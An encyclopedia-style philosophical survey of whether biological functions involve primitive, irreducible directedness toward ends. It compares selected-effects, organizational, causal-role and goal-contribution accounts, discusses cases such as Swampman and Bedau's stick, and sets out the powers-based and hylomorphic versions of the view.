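# Primitive teleology: is having a function a basic directedness toward an end, and do living things have it?

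## What it means to call directedness toward an end primitive

Teleology, from the Greek *telos* ("end" or "goal"), is the study of ends, purposes and functions. People act for ends, but philosophers have long disputed whether anything else in nature does. The dispute centres on living things because biologists constantly describe parts of organisms as being for something, such as kidneys for filtering blood and feathers for flight or warmth. Most philosophers who think these descriptions are true try to explain them by more ordinary facts, such as a history of natural selection. Others think every such explanation leaves something out. They hold that a heart is directed toward pumping blood and that this directedness, called primitive teleology, is a basic feature of the world.

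### What a theory of function has to explain

A heart pumps blood and makes a throbbing sound. William Harvey, the seventeenth-century physician who described the circulation of the blood, called pumping its chief function, and no one has seriously proposed the sound instead. But hearts regularly do both, and a complete physical description of a heart would include both. In *Function and Teleology*, the philosopher of biology Garson uses this example to ask what separates a function, which is what a part is for, from a mere effect, which is whatever else the part happens to do.

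An effect can be useful without being a function. Garson imagines a doctor who hears from the beat that something is badly wrong with a patient's heart and treats it in time. The sound has saved the patient's life and is part of the reason the heart still exists, yet it would be strange to conclude that the heart now has the function of throbbing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), a survey last revised in 2026, gives the simpler example of noses, which hold up glasses but do not have that function.

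A theory of function also has to allow for malfunction, the failure of a part to do what it is supposed to do. In glomerulonephritis, the tiny filters of the kidney swell and the kidney filters badly or not at all. The condition counts as a disease because filtering is still the kidney's function. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, holds that a thing's function need not be something it does, tends to do, or even could do. The aviation pioneer Samuel Langley built a launching apparatus to give his flying machine its initial lift. That was its function, even though the laws of physics ruled out its ever doing so. Ruth Millikan, who explains functions by their history, also allows that a device may be incapable of performing its proper function. This isn't puzzling for artifacts, because a broken camera simply cannot do what its manufacturer made it to do. But a kidney has no manufacturer,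 and Garson asks in what sense it is supposed to filter blood, rather than to support stones along its inner wall or to do nothing.

We also use functions to explain why things are there. Myelin, the fatty sheath around many nerve fibres, has the function of helping them conduct impulses efficiently, and that is roughly why the sheath is there. This looks backwards, because the sheath has to be in place before the fibre can conduct efficiently, and an effect cannot bring about its own cause. In *Teleology*, a short book on the metaphysics of ends, Tugby thinks this worry about time rests on a misunderstanding. A knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything. In that case there is no future cutting to affect the knife, so its function must depend at least partly on what the knife is like now. Tugby grants that this leaves a hard question about how a thing can be directed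 at an outcome that may never occur.

Philosophers of biology treat these demands as standard, though some do not accept all of them. Robert Cummins, who in 1975 analysed a function as a part's contribution to some capacity of a larger system, rejects the demand about malfunction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a heart with a hole in the wall between its chambers, too weak to circulate enough blood, lacks the function of circulating it. His position is defensible, but it means we could not truly say that this heart is failing at its function. This matters because the primitive view draws much of its appeal from malfunction.

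### Reduction, and where it stops

To reduce one kind of fact to another is to say what facts of the first kind consist in, using only facts of the second. For example, the temperature of a gas consists in the average kinetic energy of its molecules, so how the molecules move fully determines the temperature. Physicists can still talk about temperature, because the reduction concerns what exists, not which words to use.

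A reductive account of function is an attempt to state what having a function consists in without using notions such as "end", "good" or "supposed to". On the selected-effects account, for example, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the past. On the organizational account, a part's function is its contribution to a self-maintaining system that in turn maintains the part.

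To take a kind of fact as primitive is to hold that it does not consist in any more basic fact. Electric charge is a fair model. Physicists can measure an electron's charge and state the laws that govern it, but they do not say that its being charged consists in some more basic fact about it. A primitive fact can still have causes and effects and be governed by laws of nature.

The primitive view of function then comes to this:

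**X has the function F only if X is directed toward F-ing, and this directedness consists in nothing further.**

The words "only if" make directedness a requirement for having a function, but leave open whether everything with an end also has a function. An animal, for example, might be directed toward growing up without being *for* anything. "Directed toward" allows for failure, so a heart can be directed toward pumping and not pump. "Consists in nothing further" describes what directedness is, and is compatible with any account of where it came from. Evolution may well have produced hearts that are directed toward pumping. The primitive view rules out only that the directedness consists in that evolutionary history or any other non-teleological fact. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, makes a similar point about theism, that even if God created plants, the directedness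 can still belong to a plant's own nature.

The view does not attribute minds to organs or embryos. As Kodaj remarks, nobody who thinks that a foetus has an end means that it is secretly making plans. The view also does not require future states to cause present ones. A foetus that dies at three months was developing toward a state that never came about and so cannot have caused anything.

Koons and Pruss defend such a view in *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?*. They hold that a substance (a unified thing with a nature of its own, such as an animal) is supposed to produce an effect in certain circumstances if and only if its nature includes a power to produce that effect in those circumstances. A power here is a basic capacity with directedness built in. Malfunction is possible because an injured animal keeps its nature, and so is still supposed to produce the effect even when it fails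 to.

On the primitive view, the heart is directed toward pumping and not toward throbbing. This makes the two almost too easy to distinguish, because the view offers no deeper reason for the difference. The view also leaves open why the heart exists at all, since being directed toward pumping does not by itself explain how it came to be in the chest. Aristotle could answer this because he thought that an organism's development has its source and its end within the organism, so the end helps explain the growth of the parts. A modern defender needs a successor to that idea, or must leave the explanation to evolution and embryology.

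Critics call a view like this inflationary because it adds a basic kind of fact to the world. Kodaj calls it "spooky", a word metaphysicians use for posits that conflict with materialism. The description is accurate, since anyone who accepts the primitive view has to count directedness among the basic features of reality, along with charge and mass or whatever physics ends up with. Garson observes that modern science has not accepted final causation, or causation by ends, as a relation in its own right.

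But a longer list is a drawback, and whether to accept it depends on what the shorter list can explain. Nineteenth-century physicists tried to explain electrical and magnetic phenomena by mechanics alone, but physicists eventually accepted charge and the electromagnetic field as basic. Around the same time, vitalists proposed special forces in living matter because they thought physical properties could not account for its organization. Chemists and physiologists went on to explain much of that organization without vital forces, which fell out of favour. Both proposals were inflationary when first made. So the complaint against primitive teleology is strong to the extent that some reductive account of function succeeds, and very weak if all such accounts fail at something a theory of function must do.

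### Behaviour, language and metaphysics

Much of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish a claim about how organisms behave, a claim about how biologists have to talk, and the claim that organisms have primitive teleology.

Organisms behave in goal-directed ways. Kodaj's example is a rat in a maze with food at the centre. The rat reaches the food wherever it enters, which he calls plasticity, and it finds another route if someone blocks a passage, which he calls persistence. Following the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, he defines having a goal as having a disposition with both features. A marble released anywhere on the rim of a bowl ends at the bottom, which may look like a goal, but the marble doesn't meet the definition because barriers on the inside of the bowl will stop it.

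The rat's disposition may be wholly reducible to nerves, muscles and feedback and still be goal-directed. In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues proposed such an account for both animals and machines, on which purposive behaviour is behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Kodaj therefore adds that, for goal-directedness to be spooky, the disposition must not be reducible to the properties of the thing's parts or of anything outside it. The primitive view requires the extreme case, which he calls "maximally spooky", where the disposition is not reducible to anything, including the thing's other properties. The view also has to cover parts that have lost the relevant disposition, since a ruined heart has no tendency, plastic or otherwise, to pump, but pumping is still what it is for.

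The claim about language is also well supported. Biologists rely heavily on function talk, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it is largely ineliminable. Tugby describes how asking what the thymus is for led to the discovery, in the 1960s, of the role of T cells in immunity. But a way of talking can be indispensable in practice even if the facts behind it are reducible. Tugby attributes a similar view to Ernest Nagel, who thought that scientists could in principle replace talk of functions and goals with talk of mechanisms. Tugby calls such a world teleological "with a small 't'", and uses a big "T" for a world in which ends really exist.

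A way of talking can also be useful even if it is false. Bauer gives the example of teachers explaining the atom as a tiny solar system. In one of the views Garson finds in Kant, purpose in nature has a similar role, guiding research without being part of what the research establishes. William James went further about survival, the end people most readily ascribe to organisms. In a passage Bauer quotes, James argues that survival is a hypothesis an onlooker makes about an animal's future, and that the animal's organs are indifferent to whether it survives.

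Organisms can behave in goal-directed ways, and biologists can need the language of purpose, even if no organism has primitive teleology. If every reductive account failed, it still would not follow that hearts have primitive ends, because talk of functions might be merely useful and hearts might, strictly speaking, have no functions. The philosopher Paul Davies holds something like this view. He thinks human intentions fix the functions of artifacts, but nothing fixes the functions of natural systems. A defender of primitive teleology has to answer him as well as the reductionists.

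### The knife and the tree

A knife is for cutting because people make it and use it to cut. Its end is derivative, meaning that the knife has it only because of someone else's purposes. According to Koons and Pruss, a hammer or similar object is supposed to produce an effect if and only if its makers or users intend it to. If everyone started using an old knife as a paperweight, it could acquire a new end without any change in the steel.

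A tree's roots seem to be for taking up water, whether or not anybody wants the tree to live. If so, taking up water is an original end, one that the tree has independently of anyone else's purposes. A derivative end depends on those purposes. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) draws this contrast in Aristotle's terms, using the example of a bed. Being a surface to sleep on does not arise from the nature of wood, whereas nutrition and reproduction are part of what a plant is. One thing can have both kinds of end. A poplar planted as part of a windbreak may do badly at blocking wind while thriving as a tree. Whether all the ends of artifacts are derivative is disputed.

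An end can be original without being primitive. It is original if it does not depend on someone else's purposes, and primitive if it does not consist in any non-teleological fact. Someone who accepts the selected-effects account can say that the roots' end is original, because natural selection has no purposes, but also reducible, because the end consists in a history of selection. So the fact that nobody designed the tree does not show that its ends are primitive.

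### The question

An argument that living things have primitive teleology has to establish that hearts and roots really have functions, that no reductive account can explain what having a function consists in, and that it consists in basic directedness rather than some other addition to the world. Experiments can bear on parts of this argument, but it is not obvious that any observation of behaviour could settle it, because plastic and persistent behaviour is compatible with reduction.

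The answer also matters to debates about which things can have minds. Koons and Pruss defend functionalism, the theory that what makes something a particular mental state is its role in relation to inputs, outputs and other mental states, but they argue that the theory works only if it rests on Aristotelian powers. In *aristotelian functionalism*, Pruss (2024) adds the assumption that computers, being artifacts, are not substances, and concludes that only organisms have minds. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) treats an organism's drive as inherent and an AI system's goal as imposed from outside, and uses this difference to support the view that only living systems can be subjects of experience. It is a separate question whether claims like these need primitive teleology or only original ends that some reductive account explains.

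## Reductive accounts of function and what they are said to miss

Philosophers who try to reduce function disagree mainly about whether a part's function depends on its history or on what it does now. Historical accounts identify the function with an effect that explains why the part is there. Other accounts identify it with what the part currently contributes to the organism or to some other system.

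### Accounts that look to the past

Larry Wright's analysis of 1973 set the pattern for the historical accounts. He meant it to cover windscreen wipers as well as hearts. As Garson presents it, X has the function of doing Z when

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z results from X's being there.

Hearts pass this test. They are there because they pump blood, since animals with pumping hearts lived long enough to have offspring with hearts, and the pumping results from their being there. Past pumping explains why there are hearts today, and today's hearts pump in turn, so no effect has to bring about its own cause. Holding up glasses does not explain why noses are there, so it is an accident rather than a function. Philosophers call this analysis etiological, meaning that it concerns causes.

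Malfunction is harder for the analysis to explain. A heart that has never pumped isn't there because *it* pumps, so the analysis can count it as failing only by concerning hearts in general. The analysis also counts too many effects as functions. The heart that alerted the doctor is there partly because it throbs. Christopher Boorse published an odder example in 1976, in which a laboratory hose leaks a noxious chemical that knocks out any scientist who tries to mend it. The leak is there because it knocks out scientists, and it knocks them out because it is there, but nobody thinks that knocking them out is what the leak is for.

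Many philosophers responded with the selected-effects account, which requires natural selection. Among our ancestors, animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring than those whose hearts pumped badly, and this explains why hearts like ours are common. Selection did not favour hearts for throbbing, so throbbing is a mere effect even in the patient it saved. Boorse's leak has no function either, since it was not selected over other leaks that were worse at knocking people out.

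Biologists had long connected function with natural selection. Konrad Lorenz wrote in 1963 that a cat has sharp, curved claws to catch mice with, and explained that he meant only that selection had produced such claws because catching mice helped cats survive. In *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, Ayala (1970) argued that natural selection is a mechanistic process that accounts for end-directed structures, and that biologists cannot do without teleological explanation.

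The account handles malfunction best. On this account, a heart gets its function from its lineage, so a heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Ruth Millikan, who developed the account along with Karen Neander, gives the example of sperm. Very few sperm ever fertilize an egg, but that is still their function, because the few that did explain why sperm exist now. Paul Davies objects that if biologists sort organs into kinds by function, then something that cannot pump is not a heart, and so cannot be a malfunctioning heart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ema Sullivan-Bissett replies that an organ's kind depends partly on its structure. Her reply seems right, since an anatomist can recognize a stopped heart by its chambers and valves.

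Defining functions by past selection also raises problems. The cave fish *Phreatichthys andruzzii* has the remnant of an eye. Selection once favoured the organ for seeing, but the remnant is not a broken eye. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths therefore count only selection in the recent past. Griffiths defines the recent past as the period in which we would expect the trait to have started wasting away if it had contributed nothing to fitness.

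William Harvey discovered what the heart is for more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory of natural selection. If having a function is having a history of selection, Harvey can seem to have been talking about something else. Neander replies that she is analysing only how modern biologists use the word "function". Millikan compares her own account to the definition of water as H2O, which is a theory of what water is and not a report of what people have in mind when they use the word. Millikan's is the better answer, because it lets Harvey and a modern cardiologist talk about the same thing.

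In a newer dispute about selection itself, Joshua Christie and colleagues argued in 2022 that whether a trait helps its bearer often depends on how common the trait is, so the explanation "selection favoured it for doing F" is too simple for many cases. Samir Okasha replied that such populations may usually settle into a stable equilibrium. Garson replied that an explanation can still be good if it cites a recent or partial contribution to fitness. The simple explanation is probably good enough for hearts.

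Garson has also generalized the account so that selective retention within one lifetime can give something a function, as differential reproduction does over generations. The antibodies that a person makes against a new virus seem to have a function, even though nobody's ancestors had them. They are there because the immune cells whose antibodies bound the virus multiplied while others did not. The generalized account raises the question of whether training a machine could also produce functions. The heart's function is unchanged, because ordinary natural selection already accounts for it.

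### Accounts that look at what a part does now

Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed their organizational account in 2009, starting from the fact that an organism has to keep rebuilding itself to last. On their account, pumping is the heart's function because it helps maintain the whole organism, which in turn maintains the heart. The blood carries oxygen and nutrients to the body's cells, including the heart's own muscle cells. Throbbing does not help maintain the body in this way. It does help keep the heart going when a doctor hears it and acts, but an organizational theorist can reply that the doctor is not part of the patient's organization.

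The account explains why a heart persists, rather than why hearts evolved. Malfunction again needs further explanation, because a heart that has stopped maintains nothing. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, base the standard for a working heart on the rest of the body. The liver, lungs and veins depend for their own maintenance on the heart pumping at a certain rate, so a heart that pumps too slowly falls short of what they require.

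The account has trouble with parts that do not help to maintain the organism that has them, such as sperm. Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue that to give sperm a function, organizational theorists have to treat parents and offspring as one system that lasts for generations, and that the organizational account then has the same structure as Wright's. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, adds *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that changes the brain and behaviour of mice in ways that help it spread. These changes help neither the mouse nor the mouse and parasite taken together, yet their function is plainly to propagate the parasite.

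Robert Cummins's causal-role account drops the loop and treats a part's function as its contribution to whatever capacity of the larger system we want to explain. The heart's pumping contributes to the body's capacity to deliver oxygen, and the valves contribute to the heart's capacity to pump. Cummins does not try to explain why hearts exist. He also has no general way to tell functions from accidents. If a researcher asked how bodies give doctors clues about their condition, the heart's throbbing would count as a function because it contributes to that capacity. Critics have pointed out that, on this account, clouds would have the function of promoting vegetation. Cummins himself noticed that the appendix contributes to our capacity to get appendicitis, though it sounds strange to call that its function.

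Garson defends Cummins against the objection that his account applies too widely. He argues that the account describes a style of explanation and was never meant to pick out a special class of things. But this makes it an account of how bodies work, which leaves open whether hearts are for anything. Brandon Conley has recently tried to improve on Cummins's treatment of malfunction. In his view, a part malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems, so we can call a stopped heart a failure by comparing it with other hearts.

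On the goal-contribution account, a part's function is what it contributes to a goal of the organism. Ernest Nagel and Boorse took their idea of a goal from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and it is close to Braithwaite's. For example, mammals keep the water content of their blood near 90 percent. If it rises, the kidneys remove water faster, and if it falls, the muscles release more water into the blood. The goal is to keep the water content near 90 percent, and the kidneys' function is to remove water.

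Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, argues that this account attributes goals to too many things. Barriers can stop a marble in a bowl, but if we only nudge it, it returns to the bottom from any direction, and Bedau points out that Nagel's test requires no more persistence and plasticity than this. Nagel added conditions to exclude such cases, and Bedau responds with a series of pendulums. If a system with a goal needs two independent variables, we can hang the pendulum from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. If it needs two independent restoring forces, we can use a steel bob and put a magnet underneath. Neither change gives the pendulum a goal. Nagel's last proposal was that the balance of forces must depend on how the system is built, and not on the laws of nature alone. But the marble's behaviour also depends on how its system is built, since the marble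 no longer returns to the bottom if we shatter the bowl. Bedau concludes that these attempts fail because they try to define goals without mentioning value.

Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that a marble in a bowl has very little of it because it can stray so little from its path. If he is right, Bedau's pendulums are not a problem for reductive accounts, but having a goal does little to set a thing apart.

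Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, avoid the problem by listing the goals. Organisms pursue survival, development, reproduction and helping others, and a function is a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to one of these goals. The heart contributes to survival and development by circulating blood. If a headache sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office, it saves their life, but headaches don't do this regularly, so it isn't their function. A part malfunctions when it fails to perform its function at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation. Digestion that slows during hard exercise is not malfunctioning, because the muscles need the blood more. The account is not meant to explain why hearts exist.

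This account depends heavily on the word "appropriate", which still needs a reductive explanation. Dong and Piccinini say that populations must pursue the four goals to continue existing. So perhaps an appropriate rate is just one that lets organisms of that kind survive and reproduce. But then a goal is only a condition for continued existence. Organisms also move reliably toward old age and death, and the account needs a reason for not counting those as goals too.

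### The stick, the crystals and Swampman

*Can Biological Teleology Be Naturalized?* (Bedau 1991) contains two of the best-known counterexamples in the debate. In the simpler one, a stick floating down a river brushes against a rock, and the backwash it creates pins it there. The stick stays because it creates the backwash, and the backwash results from the stick's being there. This meets both of Wright's conditions, so by his account creating the backwash is the stick's function. But the stick isn't there in order to create a backwash, and it has no other end either.

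A selected-effects theorist can easily reply that the stick did not descend from other sticks and did not outcompete any. This reply is harder to give for anyone who thinks selection can work without reproduction. Suppose a hundred sticks come down the river and only the few with a certain shape create enough backwash to stay. Creating backwash then explains why these sticks are there and the others are not. We could exclude these sticks by requiring reproduction, but Garson's generalized account relaxes that requirement to cover traits that arise within a lifetime. Babcock argues that Garson fails to keep functions out of inanimate nature.

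Organizational theorists can reply that the stick is too simple. The backwash holds the stick in place but doesn't repair it or replace its parts, whereas the parts of an organism continually rebuild one another. This is a real difference, and it also distinguishes organisms from flames, which keep themselves going without having organs. But it doesn't explain why a complicated loop should have an end when a simple one has none.

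Bedau uses clay crystals to challenge the idea that natural selection is enough to give something a function. Natural selection requires things that vary, pass their variations on to copies of themselves, and leave more or fewer copies because of those variations. Bedau argues that populations of the simple crystals that form clay can meet these conditions. We can imagine a world that contains such crystals but no life. On the selected-effects account, some of the crystals' features would have functions, but nothing in that world seems to happen for the sake of anything.

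In *A Functional Naturalism*, Nguyen mentions an obvious repair, which is to say that only parts of living things have functions. This gives the right answer but seems ad hoc, because it doesn't explain why selection should produce functions in living bacteria but not in crystals. It also may not work on Bedau's own terms, since Nguyen notes that Bedau later defended a view of life on which the crystals count as alive.

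Babcock would accept that the crystals have functions, a view I find less absurd than it sounds. He argues that minerals evolve and that both teleology and function extend to them to some degree.

The first things on Earth to copy themselves were probably not much more like animals than the crystals are, and functions had to begin at some point. But Babcock's answer implies that having a function involves much less than most people think, and it gives no support to the view that functions set living things apart.

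The Swampman case instead removes the history and keeps the organism. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that an accident in a swamp produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. The duplicate's heart pumps just as Davidson's does, but Swampman has no ancestors, so no past pumping explains why he has a heart. On the selected-effects account, his heart is therefore not for pumping, and it would not be malfunctioning if it stopped, which is hard to believe.

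Some defenders reply that they have no patience with science fiction. Others, including Capraru, accept that Swampman's parts have no functions, and Capraru refers to Neander for reasons to find this less strange than it seems. Millikan's comparison with water also supports this reply. Some kinds depend on history. Sunburn is a burn caused by the sun, so skin with exactly the same damage from a lamp is not sunburnt. If functions are like this, Swampman shows only that our first reactions are not a reliable guide to them. The reply is consistent, but it faces a difficulty. A cardiologist would treat Swampman exactly as she would treat Davidson, so the standard she uses is not based on his ancestry.

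Swampman is no problem for accounts that define a part's function by what it does now, because his heart keeps him alive from the start. The case doesn't clearly favour primitive teleology either. Someone who takes directedness as basic still has to say whether a freak duplicate would have it, and the claim that directedness is basic doesn't settle that.

Nguyen replaces Swampman with a more realistic case. Synthetic biologists are trying to build a simple cell out of non-living molecules, and by 2016 Steen Rasmussen's team had most of the ingredients, but not DNA that copies itself. Nguyen calls the first complete cell Eve. Some part of Eve takes in resources and uses them for growth and repair, and this seems to be its function even though Eve has no ancestors.

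One could answer that the part's end is only derivative and comes from the scientists' intentions. So Nguyen adds a biologist, Alice, who bangs her head and then mistakes the part that runs the cell's metabolism for the part that stores its information. She then builds an exact duplicate of Eve. Nobody intended the duplicate's metabolic part to run its metabolism, but that still seems to be what it is for. Nguyen admits that a committed selected-effects theorist can deny this. The case is more realistic than Swampman, but it relies on the same intuition.

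Dong and Piccinini give the example of a mutation that allows a bacterium to digest a new kind of sugar. The ability is useful at once, before selection has had time to favour it. The selected-effects theorist can sensibly reply that the ability is useful only by luck at first, as a throbbing heart is when it alerts a doctor, and that it acquires a function once it has spread because of what it does. We need some distinction between being useful and having a function, and this is a reasonable place to draw it.

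### Does biology need a real "ought"?

The counterexamples leave room for repairs. There is a more general complaint that, if it is right, no repair could meet. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, makes it against both the selected-effects and the organizational accounts, in the course of asking whether organisms have interests. That pumping caused hearts to exist today, she argues, does not make it good for the heart or for anyone else that they go on pumping. The same is true of the loop in which the heart maintains the body and the body maintains the heart. Both are descriptions of what causes what, and neither gives us an end. We can put the complaint as an argument:

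1. If a heart has the function of pumping, it is supposed to pump.
2. Facts about causal histories and causal loops do not entail that anything is supposed to happen.
3. So having a function does not consist in such facts.

As it stands, the argument is not valid. One fact can consist in another even if we cannot deduce the first from the second by logic alone. For example, someone who knew nothing about what water is could not work out that a description of H2O molecules was a description of water. The argument therefore needs the further claim that being "supposed to" pump is a fact that no causal history could amount to. Whether that claim is true depends on what "supposed to" means here.

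Capraru, following Millikan, thinks that calling functions normative means rather little. A norm in this sense is any measure from which things can depart, so even a numerical average counts. The heart falls under a norm of pumping because the pumping of ancestral hearts helps explain its origin. This doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything, or that pumping is good.

Moosavi's side can fairly respond that a woman who is taller than average departs from a norm without failing at anything, while a stopped heart does seem to be failing, so we need more than a measure. The reductionist can reply that history picks out a particular measure. A heart that cannot pump lacks the effect that explains why there are hearts, whereas average height does not explain why there are women. That is enough to separate failure from mere difference. It may not be enough to make failure *bad*, but it's doubtful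 that biologists need it to be.

A vasectomy stops a man's sperm from doing what they are for, but he may be happy with the result. A doctor can agree that his sperm no longer perform their function without thinking that anything has gone wrong. Biologists likewise say what the *Toxoplasma* parasite's changes to the mouse are for without implying that the mouse's brain ought to change. When a disease *is* bad, we can usually explain why by pointing out that the patient is in pain or dying.

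Nguyen disagrees, arguing that a part of a living thing has a function only if performing it is good for that living thing, at least in some respect. Biology attributes functions, so on his view science already involves values, and no account that leaves them out can be correct. One apparent counterexample is a man under hopeless torture, whose heart still has the function of pumping although he might be better off dead. Nguyen replies that staying alive is still good for the man in one respect. Another is that in some species that breed once and die, the adrenal glands release lethal levels of hormones during mating. This helps the animal reproduce, he says, which is also a good.

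But a worker bee's sting is for defending the colony, and using it on a mammal usually kills the bee, which will typically leave no offspring of her own. It is hard to see how this is good for *her*. The altered part of the mouse's brain is a more difficult case, because it benefits the parasite instead of the mouse. One could say that this part really belongs to the parasite, or that the colony is the living thing that matters. But then we seem to be using what selection favoured to decide who benefits, and not the other way round.

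Adding value to a historical account also raises a problem. Bedau considered a combined view on which a trait has a function when its past benefits help to explain why it persists. This handles the stick example, since being stuck to a rock benefits no one. But as Garson reports, Bedau saw that the goodness of the benefits doesn't help to explain why the trait persists. Hearts spread because they increased fitness, and they would have spread just the same if increased fitness were not good.

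Some philosophers think that biology can do without even the weaker kind of norm. Davies and Arno Wouters deny that malfunction is an important part of how biologists use functions, and Wouters wants to free the subject "from the yoke of the philosophy of mind". He has a point that much of the demand for such norms comes from there. Many philosophers want functions to explain how a belief can be false, which requires a robust notion of failure. Koons and Pruss's objection to selection history belongs to that debate about minds. A standard that comes from selection or from the needs of the rest of the body appears to be enough for classifying kidneys and hearts.

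### If every reduction failed

Even if none of these replies works and each of the accounts above is mistaken, primitive teleology does not follow, since Davies could be right that nothing in nature has a function. Nguyen calls that view prohibitively revisionary, and it would surprise physiologists. But they could keep nearly everything they say about how hearts work, because Cummins's style of explanation does not require hearts to be for anything.

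We might also be projecting functions onto organisms. C. D. Broad, Andrew Woodfield and Michael Ruse have all held that we attribute functions to organisms by analogy with things that people design. Tim Lewens suggests that our sense that a single concept covers both hearts and tools may be left over from a dead metaphor. A view like this can explain why the idea of a standard comes so naturally to us, since we are used to tools, whose makers do have a purpose in mind.

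Or there may be a reduction that nobody has found yet, and philosophers are still proposing new ones. On Capraru's account, which combines history with contribution to goals, a heart's function is to pump because ancestral hearts' pumping helped animals reach states that they actively adjust themselves to reach, such as being safe or well fed. The account doesn't require selection to have eliminated rival hearts, and it excludes leaks and sticks, which don't adjust themselves to reach any state. It may have counterexamples too. But almost no interesting word has a definition without counterexamples, and we don't conclude that being a game or a chair is a basic feature of the world.

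One can even accept Nguyen's claim that functions involve value without accepting primitive teleology. He leaves open whether facts about what is good for an organism depend on anything further. If they depend on non-teleological facts, then functions do too, because functions depend on what is good for the organism.

So a defender of primitive teleology has to do more than rule out other accounts of function. She has to say what basic directedness is and what has it, and show that it explains functions better than those accounts do.

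## Three versions of the primitive view

Philosophers who take directedness toward ends as basic disagree about what has it. Koons and several other metaphysicians attribute it to powers, so they hold that even electrons are directed toward ends. The moral philosophers Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot start from the form of life that an organism shares with others of its kind. Thomas Nagel suggests that some laws of nature favour certain outcomes. These philosophers posit different things and give different explanations of failure to reach an end, and not all of them set living things apart.

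### Powers and natures

A vase can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. A vase packed in thick foam is still fragile although it would survive a blow, so its fragility can't consist in the conditional fact that it would break if something struck it. Because of cases like this, many philosophers now take powers such as fragility to be real properties that no list of conditionals can replace. A power is always a power to do something, which suggests that it has a direction. In an example from Kroll's *Teleological Dispositions*, a vase goes into a furnace instead of being struck, and it was in some sense directed at breaking even though it never breaks.

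Koons, in *Design and Teleology*, draws a strong conclusion from this. He holds that if a thing has the power to produce an effect E in circumstances C, then going from C to E is already one of its natural functions. For example, an electron has the power to repel other electrons. This power points forward to a result, the two electrons accelerating away from each other, so the electron has an end. The argument is short:

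1. Whatever has a power is directed toward the power's effect.
2. Whatever is directed toward an effect has that effect as an end.
3. Electrons have powers.
4. So electrons have ends.

Kodaj rejects the second step. He points out that an electron does not strive to repel other electrons, and that there are no better or worse ways for it to do so. He grants that we could use the word "teleology" broadly enough to cover electrons, just as we could use "leg" so that dogs have five. Part of this dispute is about words, but his point about better and worse is not. Koons and Pruss's standard for a thing is set by the powers in its nature. An injured animal can fail to meet that standard, but an electron never loses its charge, so it is hard to see what we add by saying that it is "supposed to repel" other electrons rather than that it repels them.

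The standard has even stranger results when chance is involved. A radioactive atom may or may not decay in the next hour. If it has a power to do each in the same circumstances, then it is supposed to do both and must fail at one. Koons considers accepting this result, and calls the position of such a thing "unhappy". He also considers denying that the two powers ever belong to exactly the same circumstances. The denial seems better, since otherwise every radioactive atom would be failing at something all the time.

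None of this shows that hearts or trees have ends, because a materialist could accept that electrons have powers and still treat growth as a by-product of what particles do. Koons agrees that biological ends exist only if organisms have irreducible powers of their own, such as growth and reproduction. Earlier, instead of taking ends as basic, Koons (1998) offered a definition of teleology that built on Larry Wright's.

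Hylomorphism is an attempt to explain how organisms could have such powers. It is Aristotle's doctrine that a substance consists of matter, which can take on different natures, and form, which gives the substance the nature it has. Simpson (2023), in *Hylomorphism*, contrasts an animal with a heap of sand, whose grains stay the same when someone piles them up. On his view, an animal's form transforms its matter, so the powers of its physical parts depend on the whole animal.

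Simpson compares the process that keeps an animal alive to building a house. To explain why builders do things in a certain order, we have to mention the house. By contrast, when billiard balls ricochet around a table, the process is nothing more than the separate collisions. To explain the process that keeps an animal alive, we also have to mention its end, but this end comes from the animal's own form rather than from a builder.

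This version can explain malfunction even when an organ has lost the relevant power. An atrophied thyroid gland has lost the disposition to produce hormones, yet producing them is still its function. Simpson borrows a medieval distinction between what defines a kind of thing and what follows from its nature. The ability to laugh belongs to human nature, but someone who never laughs is still human. Similarly, a power can belong to an organism's nature even if that organism lacks it. He suggests that a form can unify an organism's matter more or less completely.

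It is less clear how the appeal to natures distinguishes the heart's pumping from its throbbing sound. Human hearts have the power to do both, and if every power that comes with our nature were a function, a heart that pumped silently would be malfunctioning. Simpson thinks that the powers of the parts are meant to contribute to the natural end of the whole, so he could reply that making the sound is not a function because it contributes nothing to that end. But then the heart is for pumping only because the animal has an end, so the basic directedness belongs to the animal. Simpson also says that we learn a thing's nature by studying many examples. A critic can fairly ask what observation would show that a power is part of a nature, and not just something that most members of the species have.

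### Tugby's ends, goals and functions

In his 2024 book, Tugby tries to explain the functions of things like hearts by starting from the powers of things like electrons, without using Aristotelian forms. He follows Kroll in taking it as a primitive fact that every power is directed at an end. Kroll doesn't define this directedness, but he says it implies that a process directed at an end would reach that end if it continued without interruption.

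Like the goal-contribution account, Tugby then explains functions by goals, and he explains goals by powers. A system has a goal when it has a power that is plastic and persistent, like the rat's ability to reach the food in the maze. An electron therefore has an end but no goal, while a thermostat does have a goal, and its bimetallic strip has the function of gauging the temperature. Pumping is a function of the heart and throbbing is not, because only pumping contributes to survival.

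The directedness of powers is therefore basic for Tugby, but the heart's function is not. His view still counts as primitive teleology because he explains the function by other ends, not by a non-teleological fact. He allows, however, that the powers of complex things may depend on the powers of simpler ones, while denying that this makes the complex things' powers reducible. Suppose that an animal's tendency to survive depended entirely on the powers of its particles, each directed only at attracting or repelling other particles. Then the most basic ends would have nothing to do with survival, and a reductionist about hearts could accept nearly the whole account, rejecting only the claim that the animal's power is something more than the particles' powers taken together.

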